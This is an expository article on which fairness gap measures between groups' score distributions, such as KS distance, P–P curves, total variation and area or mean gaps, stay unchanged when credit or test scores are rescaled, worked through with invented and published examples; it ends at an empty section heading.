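# Do Fairness Gaps Between Score Distributions Survive a Change of Scale?

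## Scores, cumulative distributions and gaps between groups

Before making a decision about a person, lenders, courts and employers often use a statistical model to turn what they know about that person into a single number, the score. A fairness audit compares the scores of two groups, such as men and women, and summarizes the difference as a gap, perhaps between the groups' averages or between the shares of each group that are accepted. But scores have no natural unit, so the same model can report its output as probabilities, log-odds or credit points without changing how it ranks people. Only some gaps are the same on all of these scales, and elementary probability is enough to tell which ones.

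### One ranking, many scales

Most scores begin as estimated probabilities. Let Y be the outcome (1 if a borrower repays, 0 if not) and X the data the model has about the borrower. The ideal score is then P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of repayment given that data. It is useful because, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, the decision rule with the lowest expected loss is generally a cut-off on this score. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the cut-off is 1/2, and if wrongly accepting someone is worse, it is higher. A score need not be a probability. Their example is the body mass index (weight in kilograms over squared height in metres), which becomes a crude risk score for diabetes once somebody picks a cut-off such as 30.

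In that example, a high number is bad for the person. The convention here is that of credit scores, where a higher number is more favourable.

Logistic regression, probably the most familiar scoring model, produces scores on two scales. It adds up weighted features into a linear term that can take any real value, then converts that term to a probability s between 0 and 1. The linear term is the log-odds, log(s/(1 − s)), which equals 0 at s = 0.5, about 1.39 at s = 0.8 and about −1.39 at s = 0.2. Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2024), in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, treat both as legitimate scores because they express the same assessment of risk.

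Credit points add one more step. Sinay, Jiang and Jennings (2025), in *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores*, give the usual formula:

points = base score + (PDO / log 2) × (log-odds − log of the odds at the base score)

PDO stands for "points to double the odds". They chose a base score of 650, around which they observed about 4.7 good loans for every bad one. They set the PDO to 30, so a score of 680 should mean odds of 9.4 to 1. A repayment probability of 0.5 then becomes 583 points, and a probability of 0.8 becomes 643.

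Their own model's raw output did not match the log-odds as closely, so they fitted a curve from raw score to observed log-odds, once as a straight line and once as a cubic, and put each into the formula. Both curves always rise (the cubic's slope never drops below about 2.4), so they rank the borrowers in the same order, apart from rounding. But they spread the scores differently. With the straight line, scores run from 564 to 790, and the middle half takes up 105 points. With the cubic, scores run from 503 to 850, but the middle half takes up only 74 points. A twenty-point difference between two borrowers therefore means different things on the two scales, even though both scales come from the same model.

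Federal Reserve Board staff had the same difficulty comparing three commercial and in-house credit scores. According to the Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), "no natural, universal normalization formula exists" for putting such scores on a common scale. The staff therefore ranked the 232,467 people for whom they had all three scores and replaced each score with a percentile rank of up to 100, so that someone 5 percent of the way up the ranking received a 5.

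### Reading a gap off two curves

The cumulative distribution function (CDF) of a group's scores, F(s), gives the share of the group scoring s or less. It rises from 0 at the bottom of the scale to 1 at the top. Credit bureaus publish CDFs as tables. For example, in the table for one of the scores in Experian's *FICO Bankcard Booklets* (2025), 50 percent of people score 754 or below and 68 percent score 801 or below.

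Reading such a table backwards, from a percentage to a score, gives the quantile function F⁻¹(u), which returns the smallest score at which the CDF is at least u. In Experian's table, the median, F⁻¹(0.5), falls in the band from 752 to 754.

Now suppose a lender accepts everyone who scores above a cut-off s. The share of a group that clears it is the group's positive rate, 1 − F(s). A cut-off of 801 on the Experian scale has a positive rate of 32 percent. With two groups, a and b, the difference in positive rates at the same cut-off is

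(1 − F_a(s)) − (1 − F_b(s)) = F_b(s) − F_a(s),

which is the vertical distance between the two CDFs at s. A higher curve means lower scores, which takes some getting used to: if b's CDF lies above a's at some cut-off, more of group b falls at or below it, and fewer members of b get through.

Such distances can be large in the Federal Reserve's data. On the rank scale for the TransRisk score, one of the three in the study, 52.6 percent of Black people and 16.3 percent of non-Hispanic white people were in the lowest two tenths, with scores of 20 or less. A lender that accepted only scores above 20 would have accepted 47.4 percent of the first group and 83.7 percent of the second. The difference, 36.3 percentage points, is the vertical distance between the two curves at 20. The curve for Black people lay consistently above the one for white people on all three scores, so other cut-offs would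 also have produced a gap.

Two groups with the same average score can have different score distributions, and so different acceptance rates at a given cut-off. In *Retiring ΔDP*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023) give an example in which four members of one group score 0.4 and a fifth scores 0.9, while all six members of the other group score 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, but a cut-off of 0.45 would accept one person in five from the first group and everybody from the second.

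Two invented groups are enough to work through the rest of the theory. Let scores run from 0 to 1, let the groups be equally large, and let

F_a(s) = s and F_b(s) = 2s − s².

Group a's scores are uniform on [0, 1]. Group b's scores tend to be lower, and each is distributed like the lower of two independent draws from group a's distribution. Both draws exceed s with probability (1 − s)², so the lower one is at most s with probability F_b(s) = 1 − (1 − s)² = 2s − s². The quantile functions are F_a⁻¹(u) = u and F_b⁻¹(u) = 1 − √(1 − u), so the medians are 0.5 for group a and about 0.29 for group b.

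The table lists three cut-offs. In its log-odds and points columns, s is a repayment probability and the constants are those that Sinay and colleagues chose.

| Cut-off s | As log-odds | As credit points | F_a(s) | F_b(s) | Positive rate, a | Positive rate, b | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.39 | 523 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 583 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
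| 0.8 | 1.39 | 643 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

In general the gap is F_b(s) − F_a(s) = s(1 − s), which is zero at both ends of the scale and largest in the middle. The same absolute gap can correspond to different relative pass rates. For example, the gap is 0.16 at cut-offs of both 0.2 and 0.8, but group b passes at four fifths of group a's rate at 0.2 and at one fifth of it at 0.8.

### Three ideas of parity

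Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness criteria for scores, and most are variants of three ideas. Independence requires the scores of two groups to have the same distribution overall. Separation requires the two groups to have the same score distribution among people who go on to repay, and likewise among those who default. Sufficiency requires people with the same score s to have the same repayment rate in both groups. Calibration is the special case in which that rate is s itself. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, distinguish the three by the distribution each uses: that of the score overall, that of the score within each outcome, or the joint distribution of score and outcome.

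Independence and separation are therefore both statements about CDFs. Independence means that F_a(s) = F_b(s) at every s, so any single cut-off applied to everyone accepts both groups at the same rate. Equal acceptance rates are known as demographic parity. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, named the requirement on the whole score "strong demographic parity" to distinguish it from parity at one chosen cut-off, which can fail at a different cut-off.

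Separation applies the same equation to smaller groups. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced two versions of it. Equal opportunity requires that people with the good outcome be accepted at the same rate in both groups, and equalized odds requires this for people with the bad outcome as well. A score satisfies equalized odds if a's repayers have the same CDF as b's repayers, and a's defaulters have the same CDF as b's defaulters. Hardt and colleagues point out that if a score satisfies equalized odds, so does every decision made by applying a single cut-off to it.

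A single theorem about a pair of CDFs can cover three fairness criteria. It concerns demographic parity when the CDFs describe all members of a and b, equal opportunity when they describe only the repayers, and equalized odds when the theorem is applied to the repayers and then to the defaulters. It does not cover sufficiency, because sufficiency compares repayment rates at a given score, not how many people have that score.

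Matsui Smola and Smola prove that when the groups' overall rates of good outcomes differ, a score with any predictive value can satisfy at most one of the three ideas, unless it predicts perfectly. An auditor should therefore expect to find gaps, and the useful question is how badly the other ideas fail. Becker and colleagues prefer the word "disparity" to "unfairness" for what they measure, because even a large difference between groups may have a justification. Hardt and colleagues object that a firm can satisfy demographic parity and still be unfair, by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other.

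### What counts as a change of scale

A change of scale, also called a monotone reparametrisation, replaces every score s by T(s), where T is a strictly increasing function, meaning that T(s) is less than T(s′) whenever s is less than s′. The same T applies to every group. Converting probabilities to log-odds is one example, and converting log-odds to points is another. The function T(s) = s^k also qualifies on the interval from 0 to 1 for any positive k, and it is convenient because k alone controls how much the scale bends. With k = 2, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.25 and a score of 0.8 becomes 0.64. Sinay and colleagues require strict increase for a practical reason, which is that a scaling curve without it would lose the model's rank order.

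The definition excludes two kinds of adjustment used in practice. "Strictly" excludes rounding, which gives people with different scores the same one. "The same T" excludes adjustments that depend on the group, such as a bonus for members of b or a separate cut-off for each group. According to *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026), decisions that satisfy independence or separation usually need separate cut-offs. In the invented example, a cut-off of 0.5 for a and about 0.29 for b would accept half of each group. This has the same effect as raising b's scores and keeping one cut-off, which moves members of b past members of a and so changes the ranking. A change of scale never changes the ranking.

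On the probability scale, group a averages 1/2 and group b averages 1/3, so b is 1/6 behind. On the log-odds scale, b's average is exactly 1 behind, and in credit points, with the constants above, it is about 43 behind. Converting the scores doesn't change anyone's rank. Half of group a and a quarter of group b still clear the middle cut-off in the table, whether a lender writes it as 0.5, 0 or 583. Which measures of the distance between two groups stay the same when the scale changes, as these acceptance rates do, and which change, as the gap in averages does?

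## Why some gaps are unchanged by any increasing transform

A change of scale keeps the ranking. *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (Cheng, 2026) develops a wider theory of ranking systems from this fact. Applied to one person's score and one cut-off, the same fact explains why some gaps are invariant, meaning that no change of scale alters them.

### Both curves slide sideways together

Let S be the score of a randomly chosen member of a group, and let s be any cut-off. If S ≤ s, then T(S) ≤ T(s). If S > s, then T(S) > T(s). So the people at or below T(s) on the new scale are the same people who were at or below s on the old one, and they make up the same share of the group. Writing F for the group's old CDF and F* for its new one,

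F*(T(s)) = P(T(S) ≤ T(s)) = P(S ≤ s) = F(s).

This holds for any distribution, smooth or lumpy, and for a finite list of scores. On a graph, each point of the CDF moves horizontally from s to T(s) and keeps its height. Both groups' curves undergo the same sideways movement, so two points that stood one above the other still do, at the same distance:

F*_b(T(s)) − F*_a(T(s)) = F_b(s) − F_a(s).

The largest CDF gap, or Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, is the greatest of these vertical distances over all cut-offs. A change of scale moves the cut-off where this gap occurs but cannot change its size, even if T jumps and skips some values. A cut-off among the skipped values rejects the same people as one at the jump or just below it, so it adds no new gap.

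For the two invented groups and T(s) = s^k, a score of t on the new scale was t^(1/k) on the old one. The new CDFs are therefore

F*_a(t) = t^(1/k) and F*_b(t) = 2t^(1/k) − t^(2/k),

and the distance between them is t^(1/k)(1 − t^(1/k)). An expression of the form x(1 − x) peaks at x = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. The largest CDF gap is thus 0.25 for every k, and it occurs at t = 2^(−k). That is 0.5 on the original scale, 0.25 when k = 2 and about 0.001 when k = 10. With k = 10, most scores are so close to zero that a graph of the two CDFs looks nothing like the original. Half of group a and a quarter of group b still score above 0.001.

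### The P–P curve

Since a change of scale affects only the horizontal positions, one way to remove the scale is to discard them and plot the heights against each other. For each cut-off s, mark the point whose horizontal coordinate is F_a(s) and whose vertical coordinate is F_b(s). The result is the P–P curve,

R(u) = F_b(F_a⁻¹(u)).

R(u) is the share of group b that scores at or below group a's u-quantile. In the invented example, F_a⁻¹(u) = u, so R(u) = 2u − u². At u = 0.5 this is 0.75, so three quarters of group b score no higher than group a's median. If two groups have the same continuous distribution, the curve is the diagonal R(u) = u.

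To see T cancel, suppose that T is continuous as well as strictly increasing. Group a's quantiles then move with everything else, and the new quantile function is T(F_a⁻¹(u)). Putting it into group b's new CDF gives

F*_b(T(F_a⁻¹(u))) = F_b(F_a⁻¹(u)) = R(u).

For example, if T(s) = s^k, group a's new quantile function is u^k, and F*_b(u^k) is still 2u − u². Because T is continuous, it cannot jump at one of group a's quantiles.

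The curve has many names because several fields discovered it separately. In *ODC and ROC curves, comparison curves, and stochastic dominance*, Ledwina and Zagdański (2024) list "ordinal dominance curve" and "comparison distribution" among them, and trace the underlying idea to Francis Galton. The ROC curve, which doctors use to judge diagnostic tests, is the same curve rotated 180 degrees, 1 − R(1 − p). If a share p of the borrowers in group a clears a cut-off, the ROC curve gives the share of group b that clears it. In the invented example, this share is p², whatever units the lender uses.

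Any quantity that an auditor can compute from R alone is invariant. The largest CDF gap qualifies because, for continuous scores, it is the greatest vertical distance between R and the diagonal. In the example, the distance at u is u − u², which again peaks at 0.25. Other invariant quantities include the area under R, which is the AUC between groups, and the ratio of the two groups' pass rates at the cut-off that a given share of group a clears.

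### Why no other curve is needed

Under suitable conditions, every invariant measure is also a function of R. Suppose that F_a and F_b are continuous CDFs that are strictly increasing on a common interval, and that G_a and G_b are a second such pair, perhaps on a different interval. If the two pairs have the same P–P curve, then some change of scale turns the first pair into the second.

The proof constructs that change of scale. Let

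T(s) = G_a⁻¹(F_a(s)),

which sends each score to the score at the same percentile of group a in the second pair. T is continuous and strictly increasing because both of its ingredients are. For group a, G_a(T(s)) = F_a(s), so T does what it should. For group b,

G_b(T(s)) = G_b(G_a⁻¹(F_a(s))) = R(F_a(s)) = F_b(F_a⁻¹(F_a(s))) = F_b(s).

R is treated as the curve of the second pair in the second equality and as the curve of the first pair in the third. This switch is valid because the two pairs have the same curve.

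An invariant measure of the gap must give the same number for any two pairs of distributions that share a P–P curve, because those pairs differ only by a change of scale. Its value can therefore depend only on the curve, R, and possibly on the group sizes, which no change of scale affects. A measure that gives different numbers for the same curve and group sizes is not invariant. The invented groups have the same P–P curve on the probability and log-odds scales, but the gap in their averages is 1/6 on the first and 1 on the second, so that gap cannot be calculated from the curve.

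Statisticians call an object like R a maximal invariant, meaning that it is the same for two cases exactly when a permitted transformation turns one into the other. *Testing*, a chapter of lecture notes from the University of Washington, proves that every invariant function is a function of the maximal invariant. It gives the P–P curve as the maximal invariant for two continuous distributions under continuous, strictly increasing maps of the real line. Handcock and Janssen (2002), in *Statistical Inference for the Relative Density*, credit Holmgren (1995) with showing formally that the curve contains everything needed for a scale-invariant comparison. Lehmann and Rojo (1992), in *Invariant Directional Orderings*, applied the same method to the senses in which one distribution can be "larger" than another, and characterized those that monotone transformations preserve.

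When scores are tied, R can leave the diagonal even if the two groups have identical score distributions. Beare and Kaji (2026), in *Convergence in distribution of the P-P process in L^1[0,1]*, give an example with a jump, in which half of a group scores exactly 0 and the rest are spread evenly between 1 and 2. If both groups have this distribution, the smallest score at which group a's CDF reaches 0.1 is 0, and half of the other group scores 0 or less, so R(0.1) is 0.5 rather than 0.1. With tied scores, the distance from R to the diagonal is therefore informative only at heights that group a's CDF takes.

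The converse can also fail if the groups do not share an interval. Suppose group a is uniform on [0, 1] and every member of group b scores above 1. Then R(u) = 0 for every u below 1, whether the members of b all score exactly 2 or are spread between 2 and 3. No strictly increasing function can turn the first case into the second, because it cannot separate people who have the same score. The chance that two random members of group b tie differs between the two cases. Strictly increasing transforms leave that chance unchanged, but it cannot be determined from R.

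### What remains of a sample is its rank order

Auditors work with lists of scores, for which the maximal invariant is even simpler. If no two people have the same score, it is everyone's rank, as *Testing* also shows. A strictly increasing T doesn't change ranks. Conversely, if two lists rank the same people in the same order, some continuous, strictly increasing function carries one list to the other. We can construct it by plotting each person's second score against their first, joining neighbouring points with straight lines, and extending the line past both ends with a positive slope.

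Once scores are reduced to ranks, a comparison between groups depends only on the order of the group labels, because it doesn't matter which member of a group holds which rank. Take five numbers from an exercise in the same notes, with 56 and 72 as the scores of group a and 47, 68 and 86 as those of group b. From lowest to highest, the labels are b, a, b, a, b. Group b's average is 67 and group a's is 64. If the top score rises from 86 to 860, group b's average becomes 325 and its lead grows from 3 to 261. The order of the labels doesn't change, so the largest CDF gap is still 1/3, and a member of a still outscores a member of b in three of the six possible pairings.

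There are only ten ways to arrange two a's and three b's, so an invariant measure can take at most ten values for groups of this size. With ten people in each group there are 184,756 arrangements.

This is the founding idea of rank tests, which use only the order of the observations to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. Nikulin's encyclopedia entry *Rank test* gives the Wilcoxon and Mann–Whitney tests as examples and notes that continuous, strictly increasing transformations leave such tests unchanged. *Parametric embedding of nonparametric inference problems*, by Alvo, Lai and Yu, credits Lehmann and Stein (1949) and Hoeffding (1951) with pioneering the theory of optimal nonparametric tests, in which rank statistics are the maximal invariants.

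### Gaps in school test scores

Education researchers had the same problem with scales, and some used P–P curves to address it. Test scores, like credit scores, have no natural unit, and two reading tests may not share a scale. Ho and Haertel (2006), in *Metric-Free Measures of Test Score Trends and Gaps with Policy-Relevant Examples*, compared the gap between Hispanic and white pupils in California across four testing programs over seven years. They used only measures that no increasing transformation of the test scale would change. Ho (2009), in *A Nonparametric Framework for Comparing Trends and Gaps Across Tests*, developed this into a general method and connected it to P–P plots and the Mann–Whitney test.

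Ho and Reardon, in *Estimating Achievement Gaps from Test Scores Reported in Ordinal "Proficiency" Categories*, show what goes wrong without such a method. On a national reading test for fourth-graders, the gap between white and Black pupils' averages in Alabama fell from 32.0 points in 2005 to 25.6 in 2007. The gap in the share of pupils above the "Basic" cut-off also fell, by 5.5 percentage points, but the gaps at the "Proficient" and "Advanced" cut-offs rose by 1.5 and 1.3 points. These two gaps may have grown because more white pupils started close to the high cut-offs, so that a general improvement carried more of them across. The pattern does not have to mean that the gap was closing among weak readers and widening among strong ones.

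A P–P curve avoids having to choose one cut-off. In 2005, 33 percent of white pupils and 69 percent of Black pupils were at or below the Basic cut-off, which puts the point (0.33, 0.69) on the curve. Each published cut-off supplies one such point, even if nobody publishes the underlying scores. Ho and Reardon fit a curve through the points, measure the area A under it, and convert the area into standard-deviation units with the formula

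√2 × Φ⁻¹(A),

where Φ is the CDF of the standard normal distribution. If both groups' scores follow normal distributions, this equals the usual effect size, which is the gap in averages divided by a combined standard deviation. It also keeps the same value on every other scale, which the usual effect size does not. Ho had found earlier that plausible changes of scale could shift the usual effect size by more than 0.10. For the invented groups A is 2/3 and the formula gives about 0.61, even though neither group is normal on the original scale.

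### Which group is ahead

A gap measure can be unchanged by every increasing transform even when the group with the higher average depends on the scale. *Ordinal data* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, makes this objection to rank tests. Ranks are themselves a numerical scale, and comparing average ranks means doing arithmetic on that scale. Another scale with the same ordering may give the other group the higher average. The post concludes that the same group has the higher average on every scale only when the two CDFs do not cross.

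If group b's CDF lies above group a's everywhere, b has the lower score at every percentile. A strictly increasing transform T preserves that order, so b's average is lower on every scale. If the CDFs cross, each group has the lower CDF over some range of scores, and a transform that stretches one of these ranges enough gives the group with the lower CDF there the higher average.

In Han and colleagues' example, one group has four scores of 0.4 and one of 0.9, and the other has six scores of 0.5, so their averages are equal. If every score is squared, the first group's average is higher, at 0.29 to 0.25. With square roots it is lower, at 0.696 to 0.707. The first group also has a lower average rank, 4.2 to 7.5, and this gap is the same on all three scales because increasing transforms don't change the ranks. The blog post is right that comparing ranks is only one of several possible comparisons,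 but the difference in average rank is still invariant. It can be reported on any scale, as long as readers don't take it as a statement about average scores on the others.

Group b is behind on every scale in the invented example because its CDF is never below group a's. The CDFs for Black and white people in the Federal Reserve's data did not cross either, so no change of scale could have reversed the direction of those gaps.

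### Maps that break the order

Some measures are unchanged even by far more drastic transformations. The best known is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the shares of two groups that fall in any one set of scores. The set can be any collection of scores, such as those between 0.2 and 0.3 together with those above 0.9. If f_a and f_b are the groups' densities (the slopes of their CDFs), the total variation distance equals half the area between the density curves. In the invented example, f_a(s) = 1 and f_b(s) = 2 − 2s, so the area is 0.5 and the total variation distance is 0.25.

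Any invertible T, increasing or not, leaves the total variation distance unchanged. This distance is the largest difference between the two groups' shares over all sets of scores. T relabels the scores without merging any of them, so each set of old scores corresponds to a set of new scores containing the same people. The largest CDF gap compares shares only on sets of the form "everything up to s". An increasing T turns each of these sets into another of the same form, but a T that reorders the scores generally does not, so it can change the gap.

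Swapping the two halves of [0, 1] shows the difference. This transform adds 0.5 to every score up to 0.5 and subtracts 0.5 from every score above it. (A score of exactly 0, which has probability zero in both groups, can stay put.) Group a is still uniform. Group b's density becomes 1 − 2t on the lower half and 3 − 2t on the upper half, so the area between the density curves is still 0.5. But group b's positive rate at the middle cut-off rises from 25 percent to 75 percent, while group a's stays at 50 percent. The CDF difference F_b − F_a changes from positive to negative everywhere between the endpoints, so group b is now ahead of group a instead of behind it.

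The largest CDF gap remains 0.25 only because the map cuts the scale exactly where the gap peaks. If the cut is at 0.25 instead, so that the lowest quarter of the scale moves above the rest, the largest CDF gap falls to 0.1875. The total variation distance is 0.25 in every case.

Total variation measures how well someone could guess a person's group from the score. If the groups are equal in size, the best rule in the original example is to guess b below 0.5 and a above it. This rule is right for 75 percent of b and 50 percent of a, or 62.5 percent of people overall. After the swap, the reverse rule does equally well. This is also a weakness for an audit, because total variation is the same whichever group the score favours.

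Where the P–P curve R has a slope, that slope is the ratio of the two groups' densities at the same score, which Handcock and Janssen call the relative density. In the 1990 US census, they found about 2.2 white women for every white man at annual earnings near $7,500, after adjusting for group size. The ratio is the same whether earnings are in dollars or in logarithms of dollars, because a change of scale multiplies both densities by the same factor.

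A strictly decreasing map is a milder case than a shuffle. Lenders apply one when they report the probability of default, 1 − s, instead of the probability of repayment, s. The people with the lowest scores now have the highest, so for continuous scores the new CDF at T(s) is 1 − F(s). The difference between the groups becomes

(1 − F_b(s)) − (1 − F_a(s)) = −(F_b(s) − F_a(s)).

Switching from a repayment score to a default score reverses the sign of every gap but not its size. On the default scale, the invented groups have CDFs t and t², and the largest absolute gap between them is still 0.25. An auditor comparing the two scores therefore needs to check which direction is favourable, but does not need to recompute the largest gap.

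Han and colleagues proposed a criterion for fairness measures called "fidelity", which they describe as invariance under monotone transformations. Their formal definition is stricter, because it requires a measure to keep its value under any invertible map from [0, 1] to itself. The largest CDF gap meets the criterion as worded but fails the formal definition, as the cut at 0.25 shows. The two versions would nearly coincide if the formal definition also required the maps to be continuous, because a continuous invertible map from an interval to itself is always strictly increasing or strictly decreasing.

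The area between the density curves (ABPC), one of the measures that Han and colleagues introduce, meets both versions. It is twice the total variation distance as defined above. They prove that it is invariant under invertible maps, that it ranges from 0 to 2, and that it is zero exactly when demographic parity holds. They prove invariance by a change of variables. If t = T(s), then f*(t) dt = f(s) ds for both groups, so the integral of the absolute difference is the same on either scale. They do not claim this invariance in their theorem about the area between the CDFs.

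## Why area gaps and average gaps change with the scale

The largest CDF gap depends on a single cut-off, the one at which two groups' positive rates differ most. An auditor who doesn't know where a lender will set its cut-off may prefer a measure that takes every cut-off into account. The usual choice is the area between the two CDFs, or area gap:

∫ |F_a(s) − F_b(s)| ds.

For the two invented groups, the area gap is the integral of s(1 − s) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. Unlike the largest CDF gap, the area gap depends on the scale.

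### An average over evenly spread cut-offs

The distance |F_a(s) − F_b(s)| is the gap in positive rates at cut-off s. If scores run from 0 to 1, the area gap is therefore the average of this gap over cut-offs spread evenly along the scale. Jiang and colleagues define their "strong pairwise demographic disparity" (SPDD) this way, as the expected difference between two groups' positive rates at a cut-off drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, summed over pairs of groups. Han and colleagues define the same quantity as the area between CDF curves (ABCC). They prove that ABCC is zero exactly when demographic parity holds, varies continuously with the model's predictions, and lies between 0 and 1.

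Jiang and colleagues also prove that this average equals the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance that scores must move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. On a line, the cheapest plan pairs people at the same percentile, so the distance is

∫ |F_a⁻¹(u) − F_b⁻¹(u)| du.

The two integrals are equal because both give the area of the same region of the graph, one using vertical slices and the other horizontal slices. In the example, turning group b's distribution into group a's raises b's average score from 1/3 to 1/2. No score decreases, so the average distance is again 1/6. These distances are measured along the score axis, so a change of scale changes their units.

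The measure is in current use. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) includes ABCC in its list of group fairness metrics, and *Fairness Through Matching* (Kim, Kong and colleagues, 2025) lists both the Wasserstein and KS distances as measures of strong demographic parity. *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance* (2024) compares these two distances in theory and concludes that they are rather similar. That may be true on a fixed scale, but a change of scale can make them differ more.

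### A change of scale reweights the cut-offs

Suppose T is continuous and strictly increasing. Every cut-off t on the new scale is then T(s) for some old cut-off s, and the vertical distance between the curves at t is the same as it was at s. But the stretch of scale around the cut-off may now be longer or shorter. A short interval of length ds becomes one of length dT(s), which is T′(s) ds if T has a slope. Adding up the strips gives

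new area gap = ∫ |F_a(s) − F_b(s)| dT(s).

The gap at each cut-off stays the same, and T changes only its weight. With T(s) = s², for example, the weight is the slope, 2s, so cut-offs near 1 count about twice as much as before and cut-offs near 0 hardly count at all.

Franks and Miroshnikov (2025), in *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics*, put such weights into the definition. Their family of measures averages a cost over cut-offs, weighting them by a probability distribution that expresses how important each one is. They point out that the evenly weighted version changes under monotonic transformations of the scores, as Becker and colleagues had also noted. *Decision-centric fairness* (2025), which deals with allocating scarce resources, objects to the evenly weighted ABCC for a different reason, calling it too rigid because it enforces parity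 across the entire range of scores. A lender that would never set a cut-off below 0.3 has little reason to care about the gap at 0.1, but the area gap counts it in full.

For the invented groups and T(s) = s^k, the slope of T is ks^(k−1), and the area gap becomes

∫ s(1 − s) ks^(k−1) ds = k/(k + 1) − k/(k + 2) = k/((k + 1)(k + 2)).

The gap is 0.133 for k = 0.5, 0.167 for k = 1, 0.150 for k = 3 and 0.082 for k = 9. It peaks at about 0.172, when k = √2, and falls towards zero as k becomes very small or very large. It shrinks at these extremes because nearly everyone is crowded into one end of the scale, not because the groups become more alike. Most of the evenly spread cut-offs then fall where there are few people to separate.

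The log-odds scale replaces s with log(s/(1 − s)), which has slope 1/(s(1 − s)). Multiplying the gap s(1 − s) by this slope gives 1, so the area gap is the integral of 1 from 0 to 1. It equals 1, six times its value on the probability scale.

### How far the area gap can move

Some of this change is trivial, since multiplying every score by ten multiplies the area gap by ten. Franks and Miroshnikov mention the obvious remedy of dividing the gap by the length of the scale. For a bounded scale, this is equivalent to mapping the scores onto [0, 1] before measuring. It removes the effect of the units but not the effect of any nonlinear change of scale.

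Let T be a continuous, strictly increasing map of [0, 1] onto itself, let both CDFs be continuous, and let D be the largest gap between them. T rises by 1 in total, so the weights dT add up to 1. The area gap on the new scale is therefore a weighted average of the CDF gaps at individual cut-offs, and it cannot exceed D. The area gap was 1 on the log-odds scale in an example where D is 0.25 because that scale is infinitely long, so its weights do not add up to 1.

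Within [0, 1], the area gap can be made arbitrarily close to D. One way is to use a continuous, piecewise linear T with three pieces that rises almost entirely within a short interval around the cut-off where the gap peaks. Nearly all the weight then falls on gaps close to D. Moving the short interval to the bottom of the scale brings the area gap close to zero, because both CDFs are continuous and start from 0 there, so the gap between them is still small.

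In the example, the area gap is 0.248 under a map that makes 99 percent of its rise between 0.45 and 0.55, and 0.0066 under one that makes 99 percent of its rise between 0 and 0.01. A weighted average of two such maps is also increasing, and its area gap is the same weighted average of theirs. By choosing the maps and weights, a firm under audit could therefore report any area gap strictly between 0 and 0.25 without changing anyone's rank.

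The lower limit requires continuity. If a model gives only the scores 0 and 1, the gap is the same at every cut-off between them, so no map of this kind can shrink it.

A known inequality might seem to rule out so small an area gap. According to *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021), if the density of one distribution never exceeds C, then

KS distance ≤ 2√(C × Wasserstein-1 distance).

C also depends on the scale, so a small area gap doesn't force the largest CDF gap, the KS distance, to be small. On the original scale, group a's density is 1 and the bound is about 0.82. The map that gives an area gap of 0.0066 squeezes 99 percent of group a into the top hundredth of the scale, where the density is 99, and the bound rises to about 1.6. A KS distance can never exceed 1, so the inequality no longer restricts it.

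### The gap between averages

Many auditors use a simpler measure, the mean gap, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores. It obeys the same formula without the absolute value. Someone who scores 0.7 clears 70 percent of the cut-offs spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a group's average score equals its average positive rate over those cut-offs. Subtracting one group's average from the other's, and applying T as before, gives

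new mean gap = ∫ (F_b(s) − F_a(s)) dT(s),

which is positive when group a is ahead. The formula also holds on unbounded scales, provided that both averages are finite.

The mean gap leaves out the absolute value, so cut-offs that favour group a can cancel those that favour group b. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) splits the Wasserstein distance into a positive and a negative part, according to which group is favoured. The sum of the parts is the area gap, and their difference is the mean gap. In Han and colleagues' example of two groups with equal averages, each part is 0.08, so the area gap is 0.16. Squaring the scores changes the parts to 0.072 and 0.112, which makes the area gap 0.184 and the mean gap 0.04.

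If the CDFs do not cross, the differences between them never change sign and so cannot cancel, and the same group has the higher average on every scale. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. If the CDFs cross, changing the scale reweights the cut-offs and can reverse the sign of the average gap.

Under dominance, a change of scale can alter the size of the mean gap but not its sign. When the curves do not cross, the mean gap and the area gap are the same size, so the last section's results on the area gap's range also apply to the mean gap. In the invented example, the mean gap can be anything between 0 and 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

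### Making the gap the same at every percentile

A change of scale can also alter where a gap appears to be largest. Ding, Feller and Miratrix discuss this problem for experiments in *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation* (2014). A training programme that adds the same amount to everyone's earnings adds different amounts to the logarithms of their earnings. If two CDFs do not cross, some increasing transform makes them a constant shift apart. The statistician David Cox published this theorem in 1984 and credited it to G. E. H. Reuter. Reuter's proof is lost, so Ding and colleagues supply one for continuous, strictly increasing CDFs that stay apart even at the ends of their range.

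The construction begins by passing every score through F_a, which makes group a uniform and moves group b's u-quantile to a value v(u) below u. The next step is to find an increasing function h for which h(u) − h(v(u)) is the same at every u. On the top stretch of the scale, from v(1) to 1, h leaves scores unchanged, so the constant difference is 1 − v(1). For each u in that stretch, h(v(u)) must therefore equal u − (1 − v(1)), which determines h on the next stretch down. Each stretch determines the one below it in the same way, and because the curves stay apart, the process reaches the bottom in a finite number of steps.

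The invented groups do not quite meet the condition, since their curves touch at 0 and 1, but a suitable transform exists all the same. It is

T(s) = log(−log(1 − s)).

Group b's u-quantile is 1 − √(1 − u). Subtracting it from 1 gives √(1 − u), and the square root halves the inner logarithm. The outer logarithm turns that halving into a subtraction of log 2, so group b is behind by log 2, or about 0.69, at every percentile. On the original scale, b's shortfall is about 0.05 at the 10th percentile, 0.25 at the 75th, and zero at the top. Depending on the scale, an auditor could describe the same ranking as a penalty mainly on b's better-scoring members or as an equal penalty on all of them.

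### Dividing by a standard deviation

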